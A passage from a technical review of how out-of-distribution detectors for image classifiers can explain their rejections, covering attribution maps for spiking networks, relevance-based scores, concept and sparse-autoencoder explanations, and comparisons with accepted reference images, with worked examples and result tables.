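Martinez Seras and colleagues point out that their backward step resembles the one used to compute gradients. For a linear network the connection is exact. If the hidden values are q = Wx, half the squared Euclidean distance to the centroid is ½‖Wx − μ‖², and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

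Wᵀ(Wx − μ) = Wᵀq − Wᵀμ

This is the attribution map before the zeroing and the absolute value. In the example, the gradient is (0, 5, 5) for counts of (4, 10) and (0, −5, −5) for counts of (4, 0). The detector itself uses the L1 distance, whose gradient in a linear network depends only on the sign of each difference, so it would be (0, 1, 1) in the first case.

The method is gradient-free because it never differentiates a spiking neuron, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Instead, it treats each neuron's output as proportional to its input. Like a gradient, the resulting map shows which pixels could affect the unusual neurons, but those pixels did not necessarily affect them for this input.

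Suppose a typical accepted image has pixel values of (4, 3, 2) and the rejected one has (4, 8, 2). Neuron 2 then rises from 5 to 10, entirely because of pixel 2. Multiplying each weight by the change in its pixel gives (0, 5, 0), which identifies the right pixel and adds up to the L1 distance. But this calculation needs a reference image, and a centroid of median spike counts doesn't provide one.

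One advantage of ignoring the pixel's own value is that transposed weights can still mark the pixels of a missing stroke. Those pixels are black, so their value is 0, and a method that multiplies weights by pixel values would give them a score of 0.

### Squares and zigzags on handwritten digits

To test the maps, Martinez Seras and colleagues added artifacts to MNIST digits, so they knew what the maps should highlight. One set had a 5 × 5 square in a random corner, and the other had a zigzag line. The table gives the AUROC from the 2022 and 2023 versions, and the share of altered digits that the system wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 80% of clean ones.

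| Artifact | Network | AUROC, 2022 | AUROC, 2023 | Wrongly accepted, 2022 | Wrongly accepted, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Fully connected | 94.29% | 96.04% | 5.53% | 2.92% |
| Square | Convolutional | 76.34% | 69.73% | 44.60% | 55.14% |
| Zigzag | Fully connected | 80.80% | 83.73% | 37.31% | 27.05% |
| Zigzag | Convolutional | 75.77% | 75.06% | 43.95% | 45.11% |

The two versions describe the same method, so the differences in their results probably come from retraining the networks. These differences reach about 7 points in AUROC and more than 10 points in the share of inputs wrongly accepted. In both versions, the convolutional network missed about half of the squares.

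These figures measure detection, so an AUROC of 94.29% doesn't show that the heatmap highlights the square. Martinez Seras and colleagues judged the location by eye on a few examples. They placed the squares themselves, so they could have measured how much of each heatmap fell inside the square. The square covers 25 of the 784 pixels, so a heatmap unrelated to the square's position would have about 3% of its total there.

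They computed maps for 100 training images and sensibly started the colour scale at the 80th percentile of those values, which hides most differences that also occur in ordinary digits.

In the fully connected network, the maps highlighted both the artifact and the right-hand tip of a handwritten 5. The map of the clean version, which the system confidently accepted, also highlighted the tip. Martinez Seras and colleagues explain that fives in the training data rarely reach so close to the edge. A user who saw only the map of the altered digit might wrongly conclude that the tip had caused the rejection. Comparing the two maps shows what the artifact added.

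For an 8, the maps marked the square and the zigzag only partly. Parts of the digit also stood out in the clean image, and Martinez Seras and colleagues suggest that the clean and altered versions had different nearest centroids. An artifact can thus change the map in places it doesn't touch, because the whole image is then compared with a different group of eights.

### Coarse maps, deeper networks and wrong predictions

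In the convolutional network, the backward step stops at the output of the convolutional layers. Adding up the channels there gives an 11 × 11 map, which interpolation enlarges to 28 × 28 pixels. Each cell spans about 2.5 pixels, so a 5 × 5 square covers roughly two cells by two. The enlarged map looks smooth, but it can't show the square's outline. An artifact that the convolutional layers don't respond to affects neither the score nor the map.

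Adding a second fully connected layer made the maps noisier, probably because each backward multiplication spreads a difference over every neuron in the layer below, including those that did not fire for the image. The extra layer barely reduced detection performance, so a good detection score is not evidence of a good map. With MNIST as ID data, the fully connected network's average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 90.8% with one hidden layer and 90.4% with two.

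The maps were most misleading when the network predicted the wrong class. The network classified a 4 with a zigzag as a 9, and the map highlighted places where a typical 9 would have strokes. For a 7, the square changed the prediction to 9 and the zigzag changed it to 2. Those maps showed both the artifacts and the parts of the 7 that didn't fit the predicted digit.

This happens because the score measures distance only from the predicted class. For example, an ordinary 4 might be at a distance of 8 from the nearest centroid for fours and 30 from the nearest one for nines, with both thresholds at 10. If the network predicts 9, the detector rejects the image, though it would have accepted it as a 4, and the map shows why the image isn't a 9. It is worth computing the distance to every class before presenting such a map, because a feature that explains the rejection should push the input away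 from all of them.

### Separating extra parts from missing ones

Terres-Escudero and colleagues, from the same research group, developed a method that produces signed maps and lets the user choose the class. Their networks learn by the Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer separately to respond strongly to images paired with the correct label and weakly to those paired with a wrong one. The detector compares the resulting activations with stored training examples instead of centroids, because the centroid of two separate groups can lie where there are no examples. On 20 pairs of greyscale datasets, its main spiking version had an average AUROC of 92.30%, compared with 84.35% for the spike-count detector.

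To explain a rejection, they train a decoder, a second network that turns first-layer activations back into an image. They then search for an activation pattern ℓ that minimises

‖D(ℓ) − x‖ + α · d(ℓ, examples of class c)

Here D(ℓ) is the decoded image and d is the distance to the nearest stored example. The first term keeps the decoded image similar to the rejected one, while the second pulls it towards the chosen class. The map is x − D(ℓ), the rejected image minus the decoded one. If three pixels have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the rejected image and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 in the decoded one, the map is (0, 0.7, −0.6). The positive value shows that the rejected image has something extra at the second pixel, and the negative value shows that it lacks something at the third.

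Terres-Escudero and colleagues call the method gradient-free, and it doesn't need derivatives of the spiking classifier. But it searches for ℓ by gradient descent, which requires derivatives of the decoder and the distance. Someone who could only run the two networks forward would have to use another search method.

They tested the maps on digits and Japanese characters with an added square, random noise, an added stripe or a missing stripe. On the digits, the square and the added stripe appeared in red and the missing stripe in blue. The outlines of the digits were slightly distorted in every example. The maps of Japanese characters were noisier, and in one case the decoded image was blurred and had lost an upper stroke of the original.

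A weakness of this approach is that the difference between the two images includes the decoder's own errors, so even an ordinary character may produce a coloured outline. Running the same calculation on accepted characters would show how much of the map to disregard. The decoded image may also keep the artifact if α is too low, or lose harmless features of the original handwriting if α is too high.

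The evidence is also weaker than it appears from the pictures. Terres-Escudero and colleagues adjusted α by hand for each experiment and kept the value that gave the best map. They drew images at random, then kept those that showed the method's characteristics most clearly. The results show that the method can separate extra from missing parts, but not how often it does. In practice, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so users can't choose α by looking for the map that shows it.

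### Relevance as the basis of the score

NERO, a detector by Chhetri and colleagues, works with ordinary networks and measures distance using each neuron's relevance instead of its activation. A neuron's relevance is its contribution to the network's output. Two inputs can activate a neuron equally but give it different relevance if other neurons contribute more in one case than in the other.

With aⱼ as the activation of neuron j in the last hidden layer, wⱼc as its weight to class c and ŷ_c as the output for that class, the relevance is

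rⱼ = Σ_c ŷ_c · aⱼwⱼc / Σₖ aₖwₖc

The fraction is neuron j's share of the total input to class c. The bias, a constant that the network adds to each class's score, counts as an extra neuron with an activation of 1.

For example, suppose neuron 1 has weights of 3 and 1 to classes A and B, neuron 2 has weights of 1 and 2, and the biases are 1 and 0. The outputs ŷ are softmax probabilities.

| Activations | Logits (A, B) | Relevance of neuron 1 | Relevance of neuron 2 | Relevance of bias |
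|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8, 4 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1.7, 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

When the activations are weak, the bias accounts for much more of the prediction. This may be why Chhetri and colleagues found that the relevance of the bias separates ID from OOD inputs well. The effect depends on the definition of ŷ, which they describe only as the network's predictions. If ŷ were the raw logit, it would cancel the denominator and the bias would have the same relevance for every input.

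The fraction can also become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If one neuron contributes 5 to a class and the others together contribute −4.9, the total is 0.1 and the neuron's share is 50. Even if the class has a probability of only 2%, the neuron gets a relevance of 1 from it, which is more than neuron 1 gets from both classes combined in the first row of the table.

To compute the score, Chhetri and colleagues first use principal component analysis to reduce the relevance values to their main directions of variation. They average these over the training images of each class to get centroids μ_c. The full score is

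S(x) = (min_c ‖r(x) − μ_c‖ + λ|r_bias(x)|) × Σ_{j∈B} |fⱼ(x)|

The weight λ makes the distance and the bias term equally large on average over the training data. The final factor is the sum of the normalised activations fⱼ over B, the set of least relevant neurons. Chhetri and colleagues reason that the most relevant neurons respond mainly to features of the known classes, so signs of an unfamiliar input may appear in the others. Results were stable across a wide range of sizes of B but worse when B contained very few neurons.

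An explanation of this score has to cover all three parts. If the distance is 3, the bias term is 2 and the final factor is 1.2, the score is (3 + 2) × 1.2 = 6, and a system with a threshold of 5.5 rejects the input. With a factor of 1, the score would be 5 and the system would accept the input. The least relevant neurons therefore changed the decision, even though the distance was the largest term.

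### Results on medical images

Chhetri and colleagues tested NERO on two endoscopy collections, using two classifiers, a ResNet-18 and DeiT, a small vision transformer. On Kvasir-v2, they trained the classifiers to recognize three healthy landmarks from 2,400 images. On GastroVision, they trained them on 3,804 images from 11 normal and anatomical classes and used diseases and treatments as OOD inputs.

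A later comparison by several of the same researchers, in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It used vision transformers and added retinal scans and microscope images of tissue. The table below gives the AUROC and then the FPR95 in each cell, and includes the Mahalanobis score for comparison.

| Year | Images | Network | NERO | Mahalanobis |
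|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kvasir-v2 | ResNet-18 | 90.76% / 28.84% | 84.05% / 54.06% |
| 2025 | Kvasir-v2 | DeiT | 92.73% / 18.96% | 94.50% / 21.86% |
| 2025 | GastroVision | ResNet-18 | 75.95% / 74.33% | 65.93% / 89.69% |
| 2025 | GastroVision | DeiT | 82.03% / 76.74% | 75.68% / 81.43% |
| 2026 | Kvasir-v2 | Vision transformer | 76.58% / 55.32% | 84.10% / 40.68% |
| 2026 | Retinal scans | Vision transformer | 76.77% / 49.59% | 90.24% / 28.45% |
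| 2026 | Tissue | Vision transformer | 74.35% / 83.20% | 93.53% / 26.44% |

In the 2025 tests, NERO had the lowest FPR95 of 11 methods in three of four cases, but on GastroVision it would still wrongly accept about three quarters of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. In the 2026 tests, NERO did worse than the Mahalanobis score on all three datasets and had the worst results of all 13 methods on the tissue images. The method proposed in the 2026 paper, which disturbs concepts inside the network, had the best results on those images.

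Three of NERO's four authors worked on the later comparison, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. The choice of network probably matters more. Kvasir-v2 had the same ID and OOD classes both times, but the 2026 classifier started from weights pretrained on endoscopy images, whereas DeiT started from ImageNet weights. Maximum softmax probability also did worse on this dataset, falling from 87.05% with DeiT to 50.99%, close to chance. It would be unwise to assume that relevance gives a better rejection score than activation before testing both on the network in question.

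### What NERO's image maps explain

NERO's score contains no information about location, so Chhetri and colleagues made the image maps separately, using Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the network's output and distributes it backwards layer by layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same in every layer. CRP uses the same backward pass but lets relevance through only in selected channels.

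For each known class, Chhetri and colleagues selected the four channels with the highest relevance and mapped them on ID and OOD images. They compared the pylorus, the outlet of the stomach, with polyps, and the Z-line, where the oesophagus meets the stomach, with ulcerative colitis. Relevance was concentrated around the landmarks in the healthy images, while the maps of the diseased images were faint and diffuse.

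These maps show how strongly each part of the image supports a known class. If the map for a polyp image is faint, a doctor can tell that the features the network normally uses to recognise a pylorus are weak or absent. The map doesn't show where the polyp is, or that the polyp raised the score. The maps also cover only the four most relevant channels, but one factor of the score depends on the least relevant neurons. In the example where that factor decided the outcome, the map would omit the neurons responsible.

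To explain the distance part of the score, the backward pass would have to start from the difference between the input's relevance and the nearest centroid, not from the class output. It would still not explain the bias term, which has no location in the image, so a complete explanation would need to report the size of that term separately.

### Relevance propagation and gradients

Relevance propagation is gradient-free in the sense that it needs only activations and weights. But with the simplest rule, which NERO uses for its last layer, the result can be identical to that of a gradient calculation. For example, a neuron with inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and −1 has a value of 5. Like most neurons in ordinary networks, it passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so if its weight to the output is 2, the output is 10.

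The neuron's inputs contribute 6 and −1 to its value of 5, so the relevance rule gives them 6/5 × 10 = 12 and −1/5 × 10 = −2. The derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs are 3 × 2 = 6 and −1 × 2 = −2. Multiplying each derivative by its input also gives 12 and −2. This equality holds through any number of such layers when the pass starts from a logit.

Other versions of the rule, which treat positive and negative contributions differently or prevent very small denominators, give different maps. Chhetri and colleagues don't specify which version produced their images. With the simplest rule, any disorder in the gradients on OOD images would also appear in the relevance maps, so avoiding an explicit derivative would not make the maps more reliable.

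## Explaining a rejection by the concepts an input lacks

A heatmap marks locations in an image, but a missing part may have no particular location. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a polyp as the pylorus, the outlet of the stomach, and the detector rejects it. One reason may be that the photograph shows no pyloric opening. The opening could have appeared almost anywhere, so a heatmap is likely to be faint, as NERO's maps were, or to highlight something else. A doctor can check the explanation "the classifier predicted pylorus, but no pyloric opening is visible" by looking at the image.

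A concept is a direction or unit in the model's representation that corresponds to something people can recognise, such as fur, a beak or the pyloric opening. The representation is the list of activations in one layer, treated as a vector. A direction is a vector of length 1, and an input's concept score is the inner product of its activations and that direction. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), an input with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, while an input with activations (2, −1) scores 0.4. A unit is a single neuron, and its direction has a 1 in that neuron's entry and zeros elsewhere.

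### Comparing concept scores with an average profile

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses concepts to explain existing detectors. The method scores each patch of the image for a concept, using the patch's activation vector in a convolutional layer, and keeps the largest absolute score, so one small patch of fur is enough to give the whole image a high score for fur.

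To explain a decision about an image that the classifier labels "collie", the method compares the image's concept scores with the in-distribution (ID) profile for collies. The profile is the average score of each concept over images that the detector correctly accepted under that label. If "furry dog skin" usually scores high and this image scores low, the image lacks fur.

With 100 concepts, a user needs to know which ones matter. Choi and colleagues rank them by how much they help to reproduce the detector's behaviour. A small network reconstructs the layer's activations from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the classifier and the detector then run on the reconstruction. Detection completeness compares the result with the original:

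(AUROC with reconstructed activations − 0.5) / (AUROC with original activations − 0.5)

If the AUROC falls from 90% to 80%, detection completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. The importance of a concept is its Shapley value, which is its share of the detection completeness for images of the predicted class. Suppose fur alone gives a completeness of 0.5, an oval face alone gives 0.3, and both together give 0.9. Fur adds 0.5 if it is included first and 0.6 if it is included second, so its importance is the average, 0.55. The same calculation gives the oval face an importance of 0.35.

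This importance describes how the detector separates ID from OOD images across the whole class. A concept can be very important for collies and still have a normal score in a particular rejected image. Even an abnormal score doesn't prove that the concept caused the rejection. One could test this by setting the concept score to its profile value, reconstructing the activations and recomputing the rejection score.

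### Good concepts for the classifier can be bad ones for the detector

Choi and colleagues trained an Inception-V3 network on photographs of 50 kinds of animal and paired it with five detectors. They first used an earlier method to learn concepts meant to explain only the classifier. They then added terms that made the reconstruction match the original activations and each image's rejection score, and that separated the concept scores of accepted and rejected images. The table shows both kinds of completeness, with photographs of places as OOD data. Classification completeness is the corresponding measure for the classifier's accuracy.

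| Detector | Classification, classifier-only concepts | Detection, classifier-only concepts | Detection, detector-aware concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.977 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.977 | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.988 | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.977 | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The classifier-only concepts preserve nearly all of the classifier's accuracy but lose between 23% and 33% of the detector's advantage over chance. With texture images as OOD data, the energy detector's completeness fell to 0.557. So concepts that explain well why the classifier predicted "collie" may leave out much of what the detector uses. The detector-aware concepts also explain the classifier well, with a classification completeness of at least 0.98 for every detector.

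The profiles are useful for diagnosing errors. The energy detector accepted one OOD photograph labelled "collie" because it contained furry dog skin and scored as high for that concept as ordinary collie images do. The detector rejected an ID photograph of a horse that the classifier had mistaken for a collie. The photograph also differed from the horse profile, whose main concepts were a round brown body and a brown oval face. Choi and colleagues suggest adding horses with black and white hair to the training set. They found that the classifier's mistakes were the most common cause of the detector's errors, so it makes sense to check the profiles of other plausible classes before telling a user what an image lacks.

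For dolphins, the two main concepts were dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea. Choi and colleagues think both match human intuition, but the second describes the background. A detector that depends on the background might reject a dolphin in a pool, and a concept explanation would reveal that weakness.

Choi and colleagues learn these concepts by gradient descent on an objective that contains the rejection score, which requires derivatives through the later layers and the detector. They treat the detector as a black box only in the sense that the method doesn't depend on how the detector works. Once the concepts are learned, scoring a new image takes only a forward pass.

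The method also needs a collection of OOD images to learn from. When Choi and colleagues replaced that collection with distorted versions of the training images, the energy detector's completeness hardly changed (0.940 instead of 0.943). A harder problem is that pushing the concept scores of accepted and rejected images further apart made the example patches for each concept less alike. Choi and colleagues warn that users could then hardly tell what a concept means, though they did not run a user study.

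### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds concepts without labels by rewriting each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a representation h, it computes

h ≈ b + Σᵢ sᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is a learned direction, and sᵢ is the activation of feature i. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the representation (3, 4) can be 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or simply 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the activations add up to 7 in one case and 5 in the other, so the penalty favours the single feature. A top-k autoencoder instead keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

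People find out what a feature means by looking at the images that activate it most. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images and used a language model to describe the features. Ten features were enough to recover up to 87.8% of the performance on downstream tasks. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features can also be used to detect OOD inputs.

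### CAPS: adding the expected concepts and measuring the effect

Chhetri and colleagues (2026) turn this into a detector called CAPS (class-conditioned activation perturbations). It uses a vision transformer's final-layer class token, a vector that summarises the whole image.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the class-token activations.
2. Average the activation of every feature over the training images of each class.
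3. For each class, choose the 20 features with the highest averages.
4. Add up their 20 directions and rescale the sum to length 1. This is the class's concept vector v.
5. For a new image, let the classifier predict a class, and add that class's v, multiplied by a strength β, to the representation.
6. Run the rest of the network and measure how much the logit of the predicted class changes. That change is the rejection score.

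Adding concepts should have little effect if the image already has them. This works because the network rescales the representation before computing the logits. In a simplified version, the network rescales every representation to length 1, then multiplies its first coordinate by 10 to get the logit. The concept vector is (1, 0) and β is 1.

| Representation | Logit before | Logit after | Change |
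|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), concepts strong | 9.49 | 9.70 | 0.21 |
| (1, 2), concepts weak | 4.47 | 7.07 | 2.60 |
| (0.3, 0.1), same mix as (3, 1) but smaller | 9.49 | 9.97 | 0.48 |

The image with weak concepts gets a rejection score about 12 times that of the typical one. The image in the last row has the same mix of concepts as the typical one, but its score is more than twice as high because its vector is smaller, so the same addition changes it more. Chhetri and colleagues' approximation for the real network also divides by the spread of the representation's values. A high CAPS score can therefore come partly from weak activations in general, not only from missing concepts.

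CAPS needs only two passes through the last part of the network and no derivatives of the classifier. The derivation that justifies it uses the Jacobian of the rescaling step to predict the effect of a small addition, but using CAPS doesn't require computing that Jacobian.

The score also combines all 20 concepts into one direction, so it can't show which of them is missing. That requires comparing each feature's activation with its class average, as with an ID profile.

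Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC and then the FPR95.

| Images | Training images | CAPS | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 63,520 | 93.67% / 24.80% | 90.24% / 28.45% |
| Tissue (histopathology) | 75,237 | 95.28% / 23.17% | 93.53% / 26.44% |
| Endoscopy | 2,400 | 79.58% / 55.38% | 84.10% / 40.68% |

CAPS had the best results of 13 methods on the retinal scans and the tissue images, although on tissue its AUROC was only 0.6 points above the next-best method's. On endoscopy it did clearly worse than the Mahalanobis distance. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 800 images per class, even though they first trained the endoscopy autoencoder on a larger endoscopy collection. Changing the number of concepts or the strength β also made the endoscopy results unstable but had little effect on the other two datasets. The Mahalanobis distance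 is the safer detector when there are so few training images.

### What one blinded clinician can confirm

To check whether the features mean anything medically, Chhetri and colleagues grouped the 20 validation images that activated each feature most. They added OOD images that the classifier had confidently assigned to the same class although the feature was almost inactive. A clinician, who did not know which images were OOD, had to describe what each group had in common and pick out any that didn't belong.

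The clinician consistently found shared patterns, including the pyloric opening, the opening of the appendix, and bile or faecal staining. The clinician also picked out the OOD images and noted that they lacked these patterns. This is good evidence that some features correspond to things a specialist can recognise, and that the model can make a confident prediction without them.

The review doesn't show how often this happens. It had one reviewer, and Chhetri and colleagues don't report counts of successes and failures. They also chose OOD images with low activations, so the review can't show that rejected images usually lack the expected concepts. An image of a different disease may also stand out for many reasons. The patterns they name all come from endoscopy, the dataset on which CAPS was worst at detecting OOD images.

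A recognisable concept may still be a poor reason for rejection. If faecal staining is typical of the training images of one part of the bowel, an image of a clean bowel may score low on that feature. The explanation "No faecal staining is visible" would then be true of the image and perhaps of the model. It would reveal a bias in the training data, but no doctor would accept it as a reason to distrust the image.

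### Named features at several layers

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in July, train top-k autoencoders on several layers of a classifier. At each layer, their method, SAID, computes the cosine similarity between the input's feature activations z and the average activations μ of the predicted class:

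cos(z, μ) = Σᵢ zᵢμᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

The method averages the similarity over the layers, so 1 minus that average can serve as the rejection score. GPT-5.5 names each feature after viewing the training images that activate it most. A user can then see which named features are active at each layer and which expected ones are inactive.

The similarity is a sum over features, but splitting it into per-feature terms hides unexpected features. Suppose the class average is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the input has activations z = (0, 3, 4), so it lacks feature 1 and has an unusual feature 3. The similarity is 0.36, all of it from feature 2. Feature 3 contributes exactly 0 because the class average is 0 there, but it still lowers the similarity by making z longer. Setting feature 3 to 0 raises the similarity to 0.6, and restoring feature 1 to 4 instead raises it to 0.78. An explanation should therefore be based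 on recomputing the similarity after each change, and should include both the missing and the extra feature.

On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SAID averaged 92.4% AUROC over eight collections of unknown classes, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis score, the best alternative. On a ResNet-50 it averaged 89.6%, only 0.3 points ahead of the next method, which had a slightly lower FPR95. The averages include easy tests such as handwritten digits. On the hardest collection, SSB-Hard, the transformer version accepted 83.8% of OOD images at the usual threshold.

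The layer where a mismatch appears adds information that a single list of concepts lacks. SAID separated textures and digitally corrupted images best in earlier layers, and some unfamiliar classes best in the last layer. A mismatch only in early layers might therefore suggest a problem with the image's appearance, while a mismatch in late layers might suggest an unknown kind of object. Karmacharya and colleagues caution that this pattern is diagnostic, not causal, because a mismatch in a late layer may have started earlier.

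They also asked GPT-5.5 whether the names of the most active features fitted the image, using 200 ID images and 200 for each type of shift. The names fitted ID images more often than shifted ones, especially in later layers. This is some evidence that the names are accurate, but the same model wrote and judged them. The result also means that the active concepts are least reliable for shifted images, which most need explaining. If the most active feature for a chest X-ray is named "spider web", telling the user that the detector found a spider web in the image would be misleading.

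### Missing parts and impossible arrangements

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CoOD, which uses a language model to list the visible parts of each known class. It then uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to measure how well regions of the image match the part names. One score measures whether each part looks right. For the other, CoOD matches the parts to those of a reference image and measures whether their arrangement agrees.

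In one example, a crane barge resembled the known class "drilling platform" but lacked the platform's parts, and its layout didn't match the reference images. In another, a blue grosbeak resembled an indigo bunting but had orange wing feathers, which indigo buntings don't have. In both cases, a user can see the expected class, the part that differs and its location.

| Test | Whole-image comparison with CLIP (MCM) | CoOD | CoOD without part locations |
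|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.2% / 37.6% | 96.2% / 18.6% | 95.4% / 17.9% |
| Bird species | 75.4% / 73.0% | 95.2% / 22.7% | 92.1% / 31.7% |
| Generated objects with a misplaced part | 54.5% / 95.5% | 94.2% / 46.4% | 81.1% / 58.0% |

The cells again show AUROC and FPR95. The gain is largest when the difference is local, as between bird species, or when every part is normal but one is in the wrong place, as with a handle inside a cup. A concept list that ignores position would not detect the misplaced handle.

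The full version needs gradients because it finds the parts with Grad-CAM. The faster version in the last column skips that step and compares the part names with the whole image. It processes 85 images per second instead of 1.5, but can't show where a part is or check how the parts are arranged. A separate segmentation network could locate the parts without differentiating the model, but its mistakes would affect the explanation.

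### Phrases that distinguish two classes

A list of parts may not separate similar classes. For example, an African grey parrot and a jacamar both have beaks and tails. Jia and Wang (2026), in *PWLR*, therefore generate phrases for pairs of classes. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, a language model picks five rivals that look similar. GPT-5.1 then views example photographs and writes short phrases describing local details that favour the class over each rival.

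CLIP-like models compare each phrase with nine overlapping or neighbouring crops of an image, and the two best matches determine the phrase's score. PWLR keeps a phrase only if the 25th percentile of its scores on images of its own class exceeds the 75th percentile on images of the rival and of the other classes. For a new image, PWLR considers the five most plausible classes and tests each against one or two rivals. A class has strong support only if its phrases win against every rival tested. The final score combines this support with the match between the class and the whole image.

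A user could see this hypothetical explanation: "The image looks most like an African grey, but no crop matches 'short hooked beak', which would distinguish it from a jacamar." This is more informative than a low score for "African grey", and the user can check it against the crops.

The improvement in detection is smaller than for CoOD. Adding the phrases to an existing detector called CSP raised the average AUROC from 95.86% to 97.11% on three difficult OOD collections and lowered the FPR95 from 17.79% to 13.37%. On unfamiliar bird species, the AUROC rose only from 84.34% to 85.19%.

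### Where concept explanations fail

PWLR, CoOD, SAID and CAPS explain only their own scores. Of the methods here, only the one by Choi and colleagues fits its concepts to a detector already in use.

A concept list also can't cover features the classifier never learned. The ISIC classifier trained only on clean skin is unlikely to have a concept for ink. If the ink lies beside the lesion, every expected concept may be present, leaving no missing concept to explain the rejection. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested two kinds of image that are not ImageNet classes: microscopy images and rangoli, decorative South Asian floor patterns. Neither produced a stable activation pattern like those of cats or cars, and the classifiers spread them over many unrelated labels. There may be no single direction that could be labeled "rangoli". A partial remedy is to report how much of the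 representation the concepts fail to reconstruct. If that remainder is much larger than for accepted images, the explanation should include a statement that something in the image lies outside the list.

People or language models guess the concept names from a few example images. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the trained ones scored 0.90. In an artificial test with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. A clinician's ability to name a group of images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the same clinician also sees groups from random directions for comparison.

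The list of features can also change from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in one language model's autoencoder recurred when the random seed changed. Top-k autoencoders, the type that SAID uses, were more sensitive to the seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable features carry most of the useful signal. It would be sensible to train several autoencoders and name only the features that recur.

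Better detection doesn't prove that the explanation is right. Jia and Wang shuffled the rivals, so PWLR tested classes against the wrong ones. With NegLabel as the base detector, the AUROC fell only from 96.28% to 96.07%, compared with 95.31% without PWLR. Most of the gain in AUROC remained, although more than half of the improvement in FPR95 was lost. One possible reason is that PWLR inserts the class name into every phrase before comparing it with the image. "An African grey showing a short hooked beak" may match a photograph of an African grey regardless of how the phrase describes the beak. This might also be why 97% of the phrases passed the screening. Replacing the descriptions with irrelevant ones while keeping the class names would test this.

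CoOD has a similar problem. When Liu and colleagues instructed the language model to include rare or spurious parts for every class, the AUROC fell by only 0.1 points. They present this as robustness, which is true for detection, but it also means that wrong part names can go unnoticed by a user who reads them as reasons. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the same problem in classifiers that make every prediction through named concepts. These classifiers can perform well even when the concept activations carry information unrelated to their names.

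An explanation should keep the measurement separate from its interpretation. "There is no pyloric opening" claims too much, because a low activation could also mean that the network failed to detect the opening, and some neurons respond to the absence of a feature instead of its presence. A more accurate version, with invented values, is: "The classifier predicted pylorus. A feature that a clinician described as 'pyloric opening' has an activation of 0.2 here, compared with an average of 3.1 in accepted pylorus images." If the doctor can plainly see the opening, either the feature is misnamed or the network failed to detect the opening, and the explanation shouldn't be used as a reason for the rejection.

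## Comparing the input with one that would be accepted

Removing parts of a picture can't show that something is missing from it. In the earlier example, the classifier labels a photograph of a polyp as the pylorus. We can replace every region of that photograph in turn, but none of the edited copies will contain the pyloric opening. A concept score can identify the missing part, but it doesn't show what the part would look like in this image. To show that, we need a reference, which is an input that contains the part and that the system accepts.

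The reference for comparison can be a real training image or a counterfactual, which is a version of the input changed so that the system would accept it. A semifactual, which is a changed version that the system still rejects, helps rule out other explanations.

### Extra and missing parts in a signed difference

As with the decoded images for spiking networks, subtracting the reference from the input gives positive values where the input has extra parts and negative values where it has missing ones. In this example, the images are four pixels wide and five high, with 1 for a stroke and 0 for background. The rejected image has a vertical stroke on the right and a square at the bottom left. The known digits are a 7 (top stroke and right stroke), a 1 (right stroke only) and a 4 (short left stroke, crossbar and right stroke).

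| Rejected image | Minus a 7 | Minus a 1 | Minus a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 | −1 −1 −1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | −1 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | −1 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | −1 −1 −1 0 |
| 1 1 0 1 | +1 +1 0 0 | +1 +1 0 0 | +1 +1 0 0 |
| 1 1 0 1 | +1 +1 0 0 | +1 +1 0 0 | +1 +1 0 0 |

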